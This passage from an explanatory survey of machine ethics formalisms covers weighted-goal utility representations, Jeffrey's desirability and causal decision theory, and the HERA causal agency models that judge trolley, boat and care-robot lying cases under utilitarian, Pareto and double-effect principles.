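A formula's weight is different from its utility. The conjunction x ∧ y has a weight of −10, but the world in which both doctors die has a utility of −12. The weight is only what the formula adds to the other entries on the list. A different list can give all four worlds the same utilities. One example is (x ∧ ¬y, −1), (¬x ∧ y, −1) and (x ∧ y, −12), where x ∧ y has a different weight and x has none.

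Even the sign of a weight can mislead. Suppose that either of two ambulances can save a patient, which is worth 10, and that having both arrive adds no further benefit. If a and b mean that the first and second ambulances arrive, the goals (a, 10), (b, 10) and (a ∧ b, −10) represent this correctly. The negative weight cancels the benefit that the first two goals would otherwise count twice. It doesn't mean that it is bad for both ambulances to arrive, since that world still has a utility of 10. An auditor who wants to know what a machine values should therefore compare the utilities of worlds rather than read individual weights.

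The single goal (a ∨ b, 10) does the same job as those three. Chevaleyre and colleagues use this kind of equivalence to rewrite lists. With ⊤ for a formula that is always true, the rules are:

- (¬A, k) can be replaced by (⊤, k) and (A, −k)
- (A ∨ B, k) can be replaced by (A, k), (B, k) and (A ∧ B, −k)

The first rule turns HERA's four trolley numbers into (⊤, 6), (d1, −2) and (d5, −10), which are the constant and the two gaps from the beginning of this section.

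Weighted goals can also correct double counting. If the robot's list contains (l, −1) and (b, −1) for the lie and the false belief, adding (l ∧ b, 1) brings the total back to −1, but someone has to notice the overlap first. When Uckelman combines two lists of goals, he keeps p and p ∧ p as separate entries because checking formulas for equivalence is computationally hard in general. A list with (d5, −5) and (d5 ∧ d5, −5) therefore gives −10 in every world where the five die. That total is wrong, but it doesn't violate the equivalence requirement, since the utility still depends only on the world.

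There are alternatives to addition. Lang notes that when only differences between worlds matter, a system can count just the goals that a world violates. The weights are then called penalties, and the system can either add them or take the largest. Suppose the penalty is 1 if the one person dies and 5 if the five die. If all six die, the sum is 6 and the maximum is 5. Taking the maximum removes double counting, because entering the same penalty twice has no effect. But the sixth death has no effect either, so the maximum is a poor fit for a utilitarian who counts deaths.

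### What the weights can express

The utility functions that a list of weighted goals can represent depend on which formulas the list may contain. Uckelman, Chevaleyre and colleagues (2009) work this out for a large family of languages in *Representing Utility Functions via Weighted Goals*.

Weights on literals alone give exactly the additive functions, which the literature calls modular, because the rewriting rule for negations reduces any list of weighted literals to a constant and one weight per atom. With n atoms, the designer chooses only n + 1 numbers to set the utilities of 2^n worlds. The trolley case has three atoms, so four numbers determine the utilities of eight worlds.

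Every function from worlds to numbers can be represented by exactly one set of weights on conjunctions of atoms without negations. These conjunctions include single atoms and ⊤, the conjunction of no atoms. The weights can be found one world at a time, starting with the world in which no atom is true. Only ⊤ is true there, so its weight is that world's utility. In a world where x is the only true atom, the true goals are ⊤ and x, so the weight of x is that world's utility minus the weight of ⊤. Worlds with two true atoms, then three, and so on, each determine the weight of one new conjunction.

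The result of this procedure can be written as a single formula, known as Möbius inversion. Let X be a set of atoms, w(X) the weight of their conjunction, and u(Y) the utility of the world in which exactly the atoms in Y are true. Then

w(X) = Σ (over all Y ⊆ X) (−1)^(|X| − |Y|) · u(Y)

where |X| is the number of atoms in X. For the two doctors,

w({x, y}) = u({x, y}) − u({x}) − u({y}) + u(∅) = −12 + 1 + 1 + 0 = −10.

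If the village has three doctors and the ten patients die only when all three doctors are dead, the world where all thirteen die has a utility of −13. Each pair of doctors gets a weight of −2 + 1 + 1 − 0 = 0, because losing two doctors does no harm beyond their own deaths. The weight for all three is −13 − (−2 − 2 − 2) + (−1 − 1 − 1) − 0 = −10.

Because the weights are unique, a nonzero weight on a pair of atoms reflects an interaction in the utilities rather than a choice of notation. This holds only if the utilities are on an interval scale. Changing the zero of the scale affects only the weight of ⊤, and changing the unit multiplies every weight by the same factor, so neither change can create or remove an interaction. On an ordinal scale, any change that preserves the order is allowed, and such a change can create or remove one. For example, replacing the utilities 0, −1, −1 and −12 with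 0, −1, −1 and −2 keeps the four worlds of the two-doctor village in the same order but makes the interaction term 0.

The k-additive functions, in which no conjunction has more than k atoms, lie between the additive functions and all functions. With 20 atoms, allowing interactions between pairs takes 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 weights instead of more than a million, and the inversion formula requires the utilities of only the 211 worlds with at most two true atoms. But this works only if the designer is right that nothing depends on three atoms together. In the village with three doctors, a model limited to pairs would give every pair a weight of 0 and the death of all three a utility of −3, when the correct utility is −13.

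Restricting the signs of the weights also restricts what a list can express. If all weights are positive and the formulas contain no negations, making another atom true can never lower the utility. Uckelman and colleagues show that such lists represent exactly the nonnegative functions with this property. A designer who uses only rewards also has to choose the formulas carefully, because positively weighted conjunctions of literals can express any nonnegative function, while disjunctions of literals can't even express that two drugs are worth 1 together and nothing otherwise.

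### How long the list gets

A language that can express every utility function may still need an enormous list of weighted goals. Suppose there are 20 people at risk and a world has a utility of 1 if nobody dies and 0 otherwise. With negations, one goal is enough, a conjunction of 20 literals, each meaning that a particular person doesn't die. Without negations, Chevaleyre and colleagues show that every one of the 1,048,576 conjunctions of atoms needs a weight, alternating between 1 and −1 as the conjunctions get longer. These weights are unique, so no shorter list of conjunctions of atoms can express the same function.

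A table of worlds can be just as inefficient. If the utility is minus the number of deaths among 20 people, 20 weighted atoms can represent it, one for each person, but a table needs a nonzero entry for every world except the one in which nobody dies.

Chevaleyre and colleagues conjectured in 2006 that arbitrary formulas can be much more compact than conjunctions of literals, and the 2009 paper proves it. The proof uses a function that is 1 when an even number of atoms are true and −1 when an odd number are. A formula with at most n² literals can represent this function, but the number of conjunctions needed grows exponentially with the square root of n. It is hard to think of a moral view that depends on whether the number of deaths is even. The paper's other example, which applies when all weights are positive, is easier to imagine in practice. Suppose that each of ten households needs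 one of two kinds of relief, and a plan is worth 1 if it serves them all. The formula (x1 ∨ x2) ∧ (x3 ∨ x4) ∧ … ∧ (x19 ∨ x20) expresses this with 20 atoms. A list of conjunctions needs at least 1,024 entries, because there are 1,024 ways to choose one kind of relief for each household.

No language makes every list short. If the utilities of the 2^n worlds are unrelated, a list needs about as many weights as there are worlds. Short lists are possible when the values have some structure, and part of a designer's work is to find that structure.

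### Finding the best world

Once the list exists, the program can easily compare two given worlds by checking which goals are true in each and adding up the weights. Finding the best world can be much harder because of the interaction terms.

If the weighted formulas are all literals, the program can decide each atom separately, making p true if its weight is greater than that of ¬p. This takes time proportional to the length of the list. Finding the best world is also easy when all weights are positive and there are no negations, since making every atom true satisfies every goal.

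With weights on pairs of atoms, deciding whether any world reaches a given utility is NP-complete. A program can quickly check a proposed solution, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Uckelman and colleagues prove this using a known hard problem, which is to make as many conditions as possible true from a list such as "p or q" and "p or not q". The goals (p, 1), (q, 1) and (p ∧ q, −1) together contribute 1 if "p or q" holds and 0 if it doesn't. Similar goals represent the other kinds of condition, so a world's utility differs from the number of conditions it satisfies only by a fixed constant. A fast method for finding the best world would therefore solve the hard problem too.

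| Formulas with weights | Functions they express | Numbers to choose for 20 atoms | Finding the best world |
|---|---|---|---|
| literals | additive | 21 | easy |
| conjunctions of up to two atoms | 2-additive | 211 | NP-complete |
| all conjunctions of atoms | all | 1,048,576 | NP-complete |

The easy result for literals assumes that every combination of atoms is possible. In the trolley case, deciding each atom separately gives ¬d1 and ¬d5, the best world, where nobody dies, but the layout of the tracks makes that world impossible. Lang therefore separates the formula describing the feasible worlds from the goals, and warns that confusing the two leads to "wishful thinking". With such a formula, even additive utilities can be hard to maximize, because finding any world that satisfies an arbitrary formula is already NP-complete.

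HERA avoids these difficulties by evaluating a short list of options. The list becomes long when each option is a plan with many steps. Four possible actions at each of ten steps make 1,048,576 plans. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) concludes, partly because of this growth, that most problems posed by moral theories are intractable and that "perfect moral machines are impossible". The conclusion is plausible if a perfect machine has to find the best option in every possible case. But hardness results of this kind concern the worst cases, and don't prevent a program from solving many ordinary ones or finding a good plan that isn't the best. A trolley controller with two options only has to compare two sums, so its mistakes are more likely to come from the utilities than from the search.

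## Averaging over the ways a formula can be true

The additive rule does not assign a utility to "someone dies", because the formula is true in several worlds that differ in value. In a 1967 essay, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed a rule that assigns a utility to every formula that can be true. It gives each world a number and each formula the average of the numbers of the worlds in which it is true. *Deontic modality based on preference* (2014) traces the idea of comparing statements through the values of worlds to Rescher, among others.

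### Rescher's equal weights

Rescher was responding to a dispute about the logic of "better". In *The Logic of Preference* (1963), the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright had added a connective to propositional logic, so that p > q means that someone prefers p to q. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) sets out his five principles. Two of them make preference asymmetric and transitive. The other three break a preference down into preferences between more specific states:

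- p > q holds exactly when p ∧ ¬q > ¬p ∧ q.
- One disjunction is better than another only if each disjunct of the first is better than each disjunct of the second.
- p > q holds only if p is better than q both when r is true and when r is false, for any unrelated r.

Other philosophers, including Roderick Chisholm, defended conflicting principles. The University of Pittsburgh Press (1967) describes Rescher's essay as an attempt to systematize these theories with ideas from utility theory.

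Leaving the switch aside, the trolley case has four worlds, with utilities of 0, −1, −5 and −6 if each death counts −1. Rescher weights them equally:

| Formula | Utilities of the worlds in which it is true | Average |
|---|---|---|
| d1 | −1, −6 | −3.5 |
| d5 | −5, −6 | −5.5 |
| ¬d5 | 0, −1 | −0.5 |
| d1 ∨ d5 | −1, −5, −6 | −4 |
| d1 or d5, not both | −1, −5 | −3 |

Suppose there is also a third track with four people on it, which brings the number of worlds to eight. Under von Wright's second rule for breaking down preferences, "the one or the five die, not both" cannot be better than "the four die", because five deaths are worse than four. Rescher's rule ranks it higher, because its average is (−1 − 5 − 5 − 9) / 4 = −5, while the average for "the four die" is (−4 − 5 − 9 − 10) / 4 = −7. Von Wright was describing preferences without risk, so his stricter rule isn't a mistake, but it leaves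 many pairs of formulas unranked.

Rescher also used a second measure, the average over the worlds where a formula is true minus the average over the worlds where it is false. This gives −5.5 − (−0.5) = −5 for d5, 5 for ¬d5, −1 for d1 and 1 for ¬d1. These happen to be the four numbers that Lindner and colleagues enter in HERA, so their positive utilities for survival make sense if each number is read as the difference that the literal makes on average.

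Equal weighting is the weak point, because it treats every atom as a fair coin toss. Suppose one vaccinated patient in a million has a fatal reaction. If the language has an atom for the reaction, it occurs in half of the worlds in which the patient is vaccinated, so a program that used the average would treat the reaction as happening half the time and would not vaccinate anyone.

### Jeffrey's desirability

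Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) replaces the equal weights with probabilities. The desirability of a formula A is

Des(A) = Σ P(w | A) · u(w), summed over the worlds w in which A is true,

where P(w | A) is the probability of w given that A is true. Take "d1 or d5, not both" again. If the two cases are equally likely, its desirability is 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−5) = −3, as in the table. If d1 has probability 0.9, the desirability is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−5) = −1.4.

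For two incompatible formulas A and B, the definition implies an averaging law:

Des(A ∨ B) = [P(A) · Des(A) + P(B) · Des(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

When the disjuncts can both be true, the program first has to split the disjunction into incompatible parts. Suppose someone has died, and the probabilities are 0.6 that only the one died, 0.3 that only the five did and 0.1 that all six did. Then "someone dies" has a desirability of −0.6 − 1.5 − 0.6 = −2.7.

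A coarser division gives the same answer. Within the 0.4 probability that the five died, the average utility is (−1.5 − 0.6) / 0.4 = −5.25, so the overall average is 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × (−5.25) = −2.7, as before. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, calls this property partition invariance and argues that any reasonable theory of choice must have it. Leonard Savage's theory, the best-known rival, is sure to give correct results only when the description of each outcome settles everything the agent cares about. Nobody can list a million worlds for every decision, so being able to use coarse descriptions is a considerable practical advantage.

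Jeffrey's rule meets the requirement that equivalent formulas have equal utilities, because such formulas are true in the same worlds. The logician Dirk van Dalen, who generalized Rescher's approach in 1974, called a semantics without this property "irrational".

A disjunction of incompatible formulas can never be better or worse than both of its disjuncts. This seems right, since one of the disjuncts must be what happens. It also bears on Ross's paradox, a puzzle about disjunctive obligations in deontic logic. The restriction to incompatible formulas is necessary. In the village with two doctors, one doctor's death has a utility of −1 and both deaths have −12. If the three worlds in which at least one dies are equally likely, "the first doctor dies" has a desirability of (−1 − 12) / 2 = −6.5, and so does "the second doctor dies". But "at least one doctor dies" has (−1 − 1 − 12) / 3, or about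 −4.7, which is better than either, because the world in which both die makes up half of each disjunct but only a third of the disjunction.

Averaging makes a formula's desirability depend on beliefs as well as values. Two people can agree on the value of every world and still disagree about how bad "someone dies" is, because one thinks the five are more likely to be the victims. The desirabilities a system assigns can also change when it learns something, even if its values stay the same. Comparing a machine's numbers with a person's judgments therefore requires knowing what each believes.

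Some of these beliefs are about the agent's own choices. In the trolley story exactly one group dies, and the switch determines which, so a bystander who assigns 0.9 to "d1" is 90% confident that she will throw it. Des(s) is −1 and Des(¬s) is −5 whether her confidence is 0.9 or 0.5. But if she is certain that she will throw the switch, ¬s has probability 0 and its desirability is undefined, because there is nothing to average. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, Isaac Levi objected that probabilities for one's own acts make no sense, while Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz defended them. A programmer who uses Jeffrey's rule must at least keep every option's probability above 0 until the program has chosen.

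### The Bolker–Jeffrey theorem

So far the probabilities and utilities have been inputs. Ethan Bolker proved in 1966 that, under certain conditions, they can be recovered from a preference order over propositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory gives the conditions.

The first requires the propositions to be closed under "and", "or" and "not", including infinite combinations, and every possible proposition to divide into more specific ones. The trolley case with its eight worlds fails this requirement because its language has no way to divide a single world. Adding an endless series of coin tosses would help, since any proposition can be split according to how the next coin lands.

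The remaining conditions are that the preferences be complete, transitive and continuous, and that they satisfy Averaging. Continuity means roughly that adding a sufficiently improbable disjunct to a proposition can't reverse a strict preference. Averaging requires a disjunction of incompatible propositions to rank between its disjuncts.

The last condition, Impartiality, tests whether two propositions are equally probable. Jeffrey admitted that "the axiom is there because we need it." Suppose p and q are the deaths of two patients, only one of whom can die, and the agent finds the deaths equally bad, at −1. Let r be the outcome in which both live, with a utility of 0. If p has probability 0.1, q has 0.2 and r has 0.7, then p ∨ r has a desirability of −0.1 / 0.8 = −0.125, and q ∨ r has −0.2 / 0.9, or about −0.22. The agent prefers p ∨ r because p is less probable than q. If the agent were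 indifferent between the two disjunctions, p and q would be equally probable, and the agent should then remain indifferent when any other proposition incompatible with p and q replaces r.

If all the conditions hold, there is a probability function and a desirability function such that the agent prefers A to B exactly when Des(A) is greater than Des(B). However, there is usually more than one such pair. Set the desirability of ⊤, the formula that is always true, at 0. Joyce reproduces Bolker's equations for turning one pair into another:

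P′(A) = P(A) · (1 + c · Des(A))

Des′(A) = Des(A) · (1 + c) / (1 + c · Des(A))

Here c can be any number that keeps 1 + c · Des(A) safely above 0 for every A. Suppose a patient will either recover or die:

| c | P(recovers) | Des(recovers) | P(dies) | Des(dies) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1/2 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | −3 |
| −1/2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | −1/3 |

All three rows produce the same ranking of every proposition, including those that add coin tosses. But they differ on whether the patient will probably recover, and on whether death is three times as far from the neutral point as recovery or only a third as far. So a ranking of propositions is not enough to establish the ratios of differences, the strongest kind of match with someone's moral judgments. Someone who sees only a machine's preferences can't tell whether it rates a death as a large but unlikely loss or a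 small but likely one.

There are several ways to remove this freedom. If the agent's preferences are unbounded, meaning there is no limit to how good or bad things can get, the probabilities are unique and the utilities are unique up to the choice of zero and unit. Joyce thinks rational preferences should be bounded, and would instead add conditions on which propositions the agent considers more probable. Richard Bradley showed that including "if … then" propositions in the ranking also works.

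Savage's theory yields unique probabilities from preferences alone, but it requires preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states of the world, even an act whose outcome is "I drink lemonade in hot weather" in a state where the weather is cold. Joyce concludes that the lack of unique probabilities in Jeffrey's theory is no reason to give it up. His conclusion is even more convincing for software than for people, because a designer can store the probabilities separately instead of inferring them from choices.

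### News and consequences

P(w | A) is the probability of w once the agent learns that A is true, so Des(A) measures how welcome the news of A would be. The probability-weighted average of Des(A) and Des(¬A) is always Des(⊤), the desirability of learning nothing, so A is good news exactly when ¬A is bad news. The main objection to Jeffrey's theory is that an act can be evidence of a good outcome without helping to cause it.

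The standard example is a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. In a version with lives instead of money, a relief worker finds two crates of medicine. The open crate contains enough to save one patient. The sealed crate contains either enough to save a hundred or nothing. She can take both crates or only the sealed one. Yesterday a forecaster filled the sealed crate only if he predicted that she would leave the open one. His predictions are right 90% of the time, whichever choice people make.

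| | Sealed crate full | Sealed crate empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the sealed crate only | 100 saved | 0 saved |
| Take both | 101 saved | 1 saved |

Taking only the sealed crate is strong evidence that it is full, so that choice has a desirability of 0.9 × 100 = 90. Taking both has a desirability of 0.1 × 101 + 0.9 × 1 = 11, so Jeffrey's rule favours leaving the open crate behind. But the forecaster has already packed the sealed crate, and the choice cannot change its contents, so taking both saves one more patient whether the sealed crate is full or empty.

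Causal decision theory, which Allan Gibbard, William Harper, David Lewis and others developed, replaces the probabilities. Let each K be a hypothesis about everything relevant that the act can't influence. The utility of an act is then

U(A) = Σ P(K) · Des(A ∧ K).

The weight P(K) doesn't depend on A. If the sealed crate is full with probability q, taking it alone has a utility of 100q and taking both has 100q + 1, so taking both is better for every q.

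Defenders of the first answer point out that people who take only the sealed crate save 90 patients on average, while the others save 11. The causal theorist replies that the first group did better because the forecaster gave them fuller crates, and that each of them could have saved one more patient. This reply is persuasive if the question is what to do with the crates as they stand. The averages are relevant instead to what sort of person it would have been useful to be before the forecaster made his prediction.

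The same mistake can occur without a forecaster. Suppose a hospital gives its strongest drug mainly to the sickest patients. Its records then show many deaths among those who received the drug, even if it saves lives. A program that estimates P(death | drug) from these records without accounting for how sick each patient was will treat receiving the drug as a sign of likely death and withhold it.

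In response to this objection, Jeffrey changed his theory in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983). He asked agents to choose an act that they would still prefer after deciding on it. Suppose the relief worker has decided to take only the sealed crate, and so thinks it is full with probability 0.9. If what she then does gives no further evidence about the prediction, switching to both crates has a desirability of 0.9 × 101 + 0.1 × 1 = 91, while carrying out her decision has 90. She would then prefer to switch, so her decision is unstable. If she has decided to take both, carrying out that decision has a desirability of 11 and switching has 10, so the decision is stable.

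This agrees with causal decision theory, but it assumes that the forecaster predicts decisions. Bas van Fraassen noticed, and Jeffrey acknowledged, that if the forecaster can also foresee slips between deciding and acting, the act remains evidence about the crate after the decision, and taking only the sealed crate again ranks higher. In his last book, *Subjective Probability* (2004), Jeffrey instead concluded that Newcomb problems aren't decision problems at all, because an agent who accepts such a correlation is merely finding out what she is already set to do. This reply protects the theory only by excluding the troublesome cases, which a machine may actually face if its designers can predict its behaviour.

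Joyce accepts that Jeffrey's theory fails as a rule for choosing acts, but argues that causal decision theory needs it as an account of desire. The causal formula supports this, since it still contains Des(A ∧ K). For example, it requires a value for taking both crates when the sealed one is full, and that situation can itself turn out in many ways. So a designer can average over the ways a formula can be true when evaluating outcomes, and use causal probabilities when comparing acts.

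### Small chances of grave harm

Both theories take averages, and an average can hide a small chance of something terrible. *Towards Developing Ethical Reasoners* (Upreti, Ciupa and Belle, 2025) describes a machine ethics framework that selects the act with the greatest expected utility. It weights an act's utilities by the probability of each circumstance, such as a pedestrian on the road, and by the probability that each ethical priority applies in that circumstance.

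Suppose a self-driving car can take a shortcut that saves its passenger ten minutes, with a utility of 1, but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a pedestrian, with a utility of −5,000. The average utility is 0.9999 − 0.5, or about 0.5. The longer route has a utility of 0, so the car takes the shortcut. A harmless route that saved five minutes could also score 0.5, so the score doesn't distinguish it from the route that might kill someone.

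A defender of averages can reply that −5,000 is too small a penalty. With −20,000, the shortcut's average falls to about −1, and the car takes the longer route. But with any finite penalty, the car will still risk a life to save ten minutes if the probability of harm is low enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that people also take small risks of death for small gains, as when they cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill. This is a good argument against refusing all risk, but a weaker defence of the car, because people who cross a street risk their own lives for their own gain, whereas the pedestrian gets nothing from the ten minutes saved.

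Other attitudes to risk cannot be represented by any choice of utilities. In a problem due to the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. If u($0) = 0, the first preference implies that 0.34 · u($2,400) > 0.33 · u($2,500), and the second implies the opposite. Someone who applied the same attitude to lives saved would make moral judgments that no average of fixed utilities could reproduce.

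John Broome suggests that getting nothing after turning down a sure gain is a different outcome from just getting nothing, perhaps because of the regret. A designer could add an atom to represent this difference. But the same move can explain away almost any violation of the theory, so the designer needs an independent reason to think the extra atom matters. Lara Buchak keeps the same outcomes and changes the rule, so that the weight of a bad outcome depends on what else might have happened.

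*Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* responds to the problem with a procedure from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. The program lists each act's possible outcomes and judges the choice in hindsight from each one. An outcome counts against an act if another act could have turned out better and had at least as high an expected utility. The program chooses an act that is acceptable under all of its possible outcomes or, if there is none, the act most likely to have an acceptable outcome.

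In the paper's example, a student asks a university library's system for help the night before a test. The system could recommend a book that it knows about only from other students' borrowing records. The recommendation raises the chance of passing from 0.3 to 0.54, but there is a 0.05 chance that the other students find out. If passing has a utility of 1 and discovery has a utility of −1, recommending the book has an expected utility of 0.49, against 0.3 for staying silent, so the system recommends it. If discovery has a utility of −5 instead, the expected utility of recommending the book falls to 0.29, and the system stays silent.

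A plain average gives the same verdicts, because the act with the greatest expected utility always passes the second half of the test, so the program never rejects it. In the car example, the shortcut would still be acceptable when looking back from the pedestrian's death. Retrospection alone adds the possible death to the record of the argument but doesn't change the choice.

The paper's utility classes do change it, because no amount of benefit in a lower class can compensate for a harm in a higher one. If discovery is in the higher class and passing is in the lower, the system stays silent, and no one has to decide whether discovery is five times as bad as passing is good. If pedestrians' deaths are in the higher class, the car takes the longer route.

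The drawback, which the paper acknowledges, is that the higher class has priority however unlikely the harm is. The library would stay silent even if the chance of discovery were one in a billion. A car that followed this rule strictly could hardly make any trip, since every trip carries some risk to pedestrians. In climate policy, Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches defend a similar ranking as a form of the precautionary principle. H. Orri Stefánsson objects that, when the harm comes in degrees, as in public health, a trivial difference in the higher class outweighs everything below it.

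The car could leave the garage if the program forbade an act only when the chance of a grave harm exceeded some limit, say 1%. Hansson considers such limits but finds no agreed way to set them. If the limit rises with the expected benefit, the rule starts to turn back into the average it was meant to replace. A fixed limit applies to each act separately, so a machine that takes a hundred independent risks of 0.9% never exceeds it but has about a 60% chance of causing the harm at least once.

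## From utilities to permissible actions in causal models

Summing or averaging utilities ranks acts, but a robot also needs a rule to decide from these numbers whether an act is permissible. HERA contains several such rules and applies them all to the same description of a situation, which Lindner and colleagues call a causal agency model. If the rules give different results, the robot can hesitate or ask a person. Some rules use only the utilities, while others also depend on what the act causes and what the agent intends, so they can forbid the act with the highest total utility.

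### Actions, equations and causes

A causal agency model has six parts. In the trolley case they are:

- actions: s (the bystander throws the switch) and r (the bystander refrains)
- consequences: d1 and d5
- causal equations: d1 := s and d5 := ¬s
- intentions: by throwing the switch, the bystander intends s and ¬d5
- utilities: 0 for the actions and, as before, −1 and −5 for the deaths and 1 and 5 for survival
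- options: either s is true and r is false, or the reverse

The sign := makes an equation one-way, so d1 := s derives the death from the switch but not the reverse. Once an option fixes the actions, HERA computes the consequences that depend only on actions, then the consequences that depend on those, and so on. It doesn't allow circular equations, so every consequence gets a definite value.

The care robot's lie to Mr. Smith starts a chain of this kind. Let l mean that the robot lies, b that Mr. Smith has the false belief, m that he is motivated, e that he exercises and h that he is healthy. The equations are b := l, m := b, e := m and h := e. If l is true, so are the other four.

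The designer also supplies the intentions. They have to be consistent, include the act itself and contain only consequences that the act influences.

HERA uses a counterfactual test for causation. In a given option, y is a but-for cause of z if y and z are both true and z becomes false when the program forces y to be false. Forcing y overrides y's own equation but leaves the other equations unchanged. When the bystander throws the switch, forcing s to be false makes d1 false and d5 true, so s causes both the one death and the survival of the five. Forcing d1 to be false has no effect on d5, because d5 depends only on s, so the one death is not a cause of the five people's survival.

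### Three principles

HERA's utilitarian principle is the act utilitarian test, which ignores the agent's intentions and means.

The Pareto principle forbids an option only if another one dominates it. Option x dominates option y when all of y's good consequences also hold in x, all of x's bad consequences also hold in y, and x either has a good consequence that y lacks or lacks a bad one that y has. "Good" and "bad" mean having positive and negative utility, so only the signs of the utilities matter, not their size.

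The principle of double effect comes from Catholic theology and deals with acts that have both good and bad effects. HERA permits an act under this principle if it meets five conditions:

- The act itself is good or neutral.
- The agent intends nothing bad.
- The agent intends something good.
- No bad consequence is a cause of a good one.
- The consequences that the act causes have a positive total.

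Only the last condition involves adding utilities, and causation determines which ones are added. The other four depend only on the sign of each utility. Two of these are about intention, and the ban on bad means is about causation.

Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that some other principles require representing the people affected as agents, which their models don't do. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) adds predicates for treating someone as a means or as an end. HERA now has Python and Prolog versions, and the University of Edinburgh's *machine ethics part ii* lists separate tutorials for HERA's utility-based and Kantian models.

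### The trolley, the boat and the lie

In the boat dilemma, let t mean that the crew throws the biggest person into the sea, k that the boat sinks, p1 that the biggest person dies and p3 that the other three die. The equations are k := ¬t, p1 := t ∨ k and p3 := k, so the biggest person dies either way. The utilities are −1 for p1, −3 for p3, 1 for ¬p1 and 3 for ¬p3. The crew intends ¬p3.

Lindner and colleagues report these verdicts:

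| Principle | Throw the switch | Refrain | Throw the person | Refrain | Lie | Refrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | permissible | forbidden | permissible | forbidden | permissible | forbidden |
| Double effect | permissible | n/a | permissible | n/a | forbidden | n/a |
| Pareto | permissible | permissible | permissible | forbidden | permissible | permissible |

The utilitarian principle permits the act in all three cases because acting has the higher total utility: 4 against −4 for the trolley, 2 against −4 for the boat and 4 against −5 for the lie. The Pareto principle permits both options in the trolley and lie cases because neither option dominates. Throwing the switch kills someone who would survive if the switch were left alone, and lying produces a false belief that honesty would avoid. In the boat case, the principle forbids refraining because it kills the person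 who would die anyway and three others.

Double effect forbids the lie because a bad consequence, Mr. Smith's false belief (b), causes the good one, his health. If the program sets b to false while the robot still lies, Mr. Smith is never motivated, never exercises and isn't healthy. If a designer assigns the −1 to the act of lying instead of the false belief, double effect still forbids the lie, but because the act is bad in itself.

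More surprisingly, double effect permits throwing someone into the sea. Lindner and colleagues explain that t is not a but-for cause of p1, because the biggest person would have drowned with the others anyway. This is a weakness of the but-for test, since the crew did contribute to the death. The logician Joseph Halpern, on whose work HERA builds, has more elaborate definitions of causation to deal with such cases, but Lindner and colleagues use the simpler one.

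A better definition would not change the verdict in this model, though. If the death counted as an effect of the throw, the total would still be −1 + 3 = 2. The death would also not be a means of saving the others, because in the equations their survival depends on the boat staying afloat, and forcing p1 to be false doesn't sink the boat.

### Why refraining gets no verdict

HERA treats refraining as a separate action variable, r, that appears in no equation. Forcing r to be false changes nothing, so refraining causes nothing, and Lindner and colleagues see no sense in applying a principle about an act's effects to it. Their text is less consistent than their table, because it also calls refraining permissible in the trolley and lying cases. Taken literally, their definition forbids refraining. Intentions may contain only what the act influences, so someone who refrains can't intend a good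 consequence. The definition also requires a positive total, and the total over no consequences is 0. In the lying case, it would then forbid both options.

The convention about r also settles the moral question of whether refraining counts as causing the five deaths. When the bystander refrains, ¬s (not throwing the switch) is a but-for cause of the deaths, because forcing s to be true would save the five people. But the principle evaluates r instead of ¬s. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026), by contrast, writes an omission as the negation of "agent a does b" and allows omissions to be causes, though it notes that philosophers still dispute whether they can be.

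If a designer broke HERA's convention and wrote d5 := r instead of d5 := ¬s, each option would have the same consequences, so the utilitarian and Pareto verdicts would not change. But double effect would forbid throwing the switch. When the bystander throws it, r is already false, so the five would live even if s were forced to be false too. Throwing the switch would therefore cause only the one death.

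### Changing the numbers

The published utilities are one choice among many. The next table shows the verdict on the act (throwing the switch, throwing the person or lying) under HERA's definitions with other utilities.

| Change | Utilitarian | Double effect | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley: one person on each track | permissible | forbidden | permissible |
| Trolley: survival has a utility of 0 | permissible | forbidden | permissible |
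| Boat: the biggest person's death has −100 | permissible | permissible | permissible |
| Lie: the false belief has −11 | forbidden | forbidden | permissible |
| Lie: the false belief has 0 | permissible | permissible | permissible |

The boat verdicts are the most stable. The biggest person dies in both options, so the utility of that death cancels out of the utilitarian comparison. Double effect doesn't count that utility either, because the act doesn't cause the death. The crew may therefore throw the person overboard however heavily the designer weights the death.

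Setting the utility of survival to 0 turns the trolley totals back into −1 and −5, which represent the same preferences on an interval scale. The utilitarian verdict stays the same, but double effect forbids throwing the switch because the bystander no longer intends anything good. Double effect needs a fixed zero that separates good from bad, and preferences over gambles don't provide one. *A logic for instrumental obligation* (2025) avoids the problem by combining a causal model with a priority ordering instead of numeric utilities. It counts an action as obligatory if it achieves the goal in a best way. But an ordering alone can't express double effect's condition that the good effects outweigh the bad.

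The lying example shows that the verdict of double effect can change abruptly near zero utility. If the false belief has a utility of −1, the robot may not lie even if Mr. Smith's health is worth a million, but if the utility is 0, it may lie for any benefit. The Pareto principle's verdict also changes at 0, because a harmless lie dominates refraining, so the robot is forbidden to refrain from lying.

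#### The house that would not evacuate

Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, report a real modelling error of this kind. They used Juno, a reimplementation of HERA, to model a smart home that must respond to a fire at night. The house should turn on the lights so that people can see their way out. They assigned a utility of −1 to having the lights on, because this uses resources, and a utility of 10 to people's safety.

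Turning on the lights and evacuating has a total utility of 9, but the principle of double effect forbids it. Having the lights on is bad, and nobody reaches safety without them, so the house would be using a bad means to a good end. The developers had not foreseen this. In their model, the house also intends the lights to be on, which violates the principle's ban on intending something bad.

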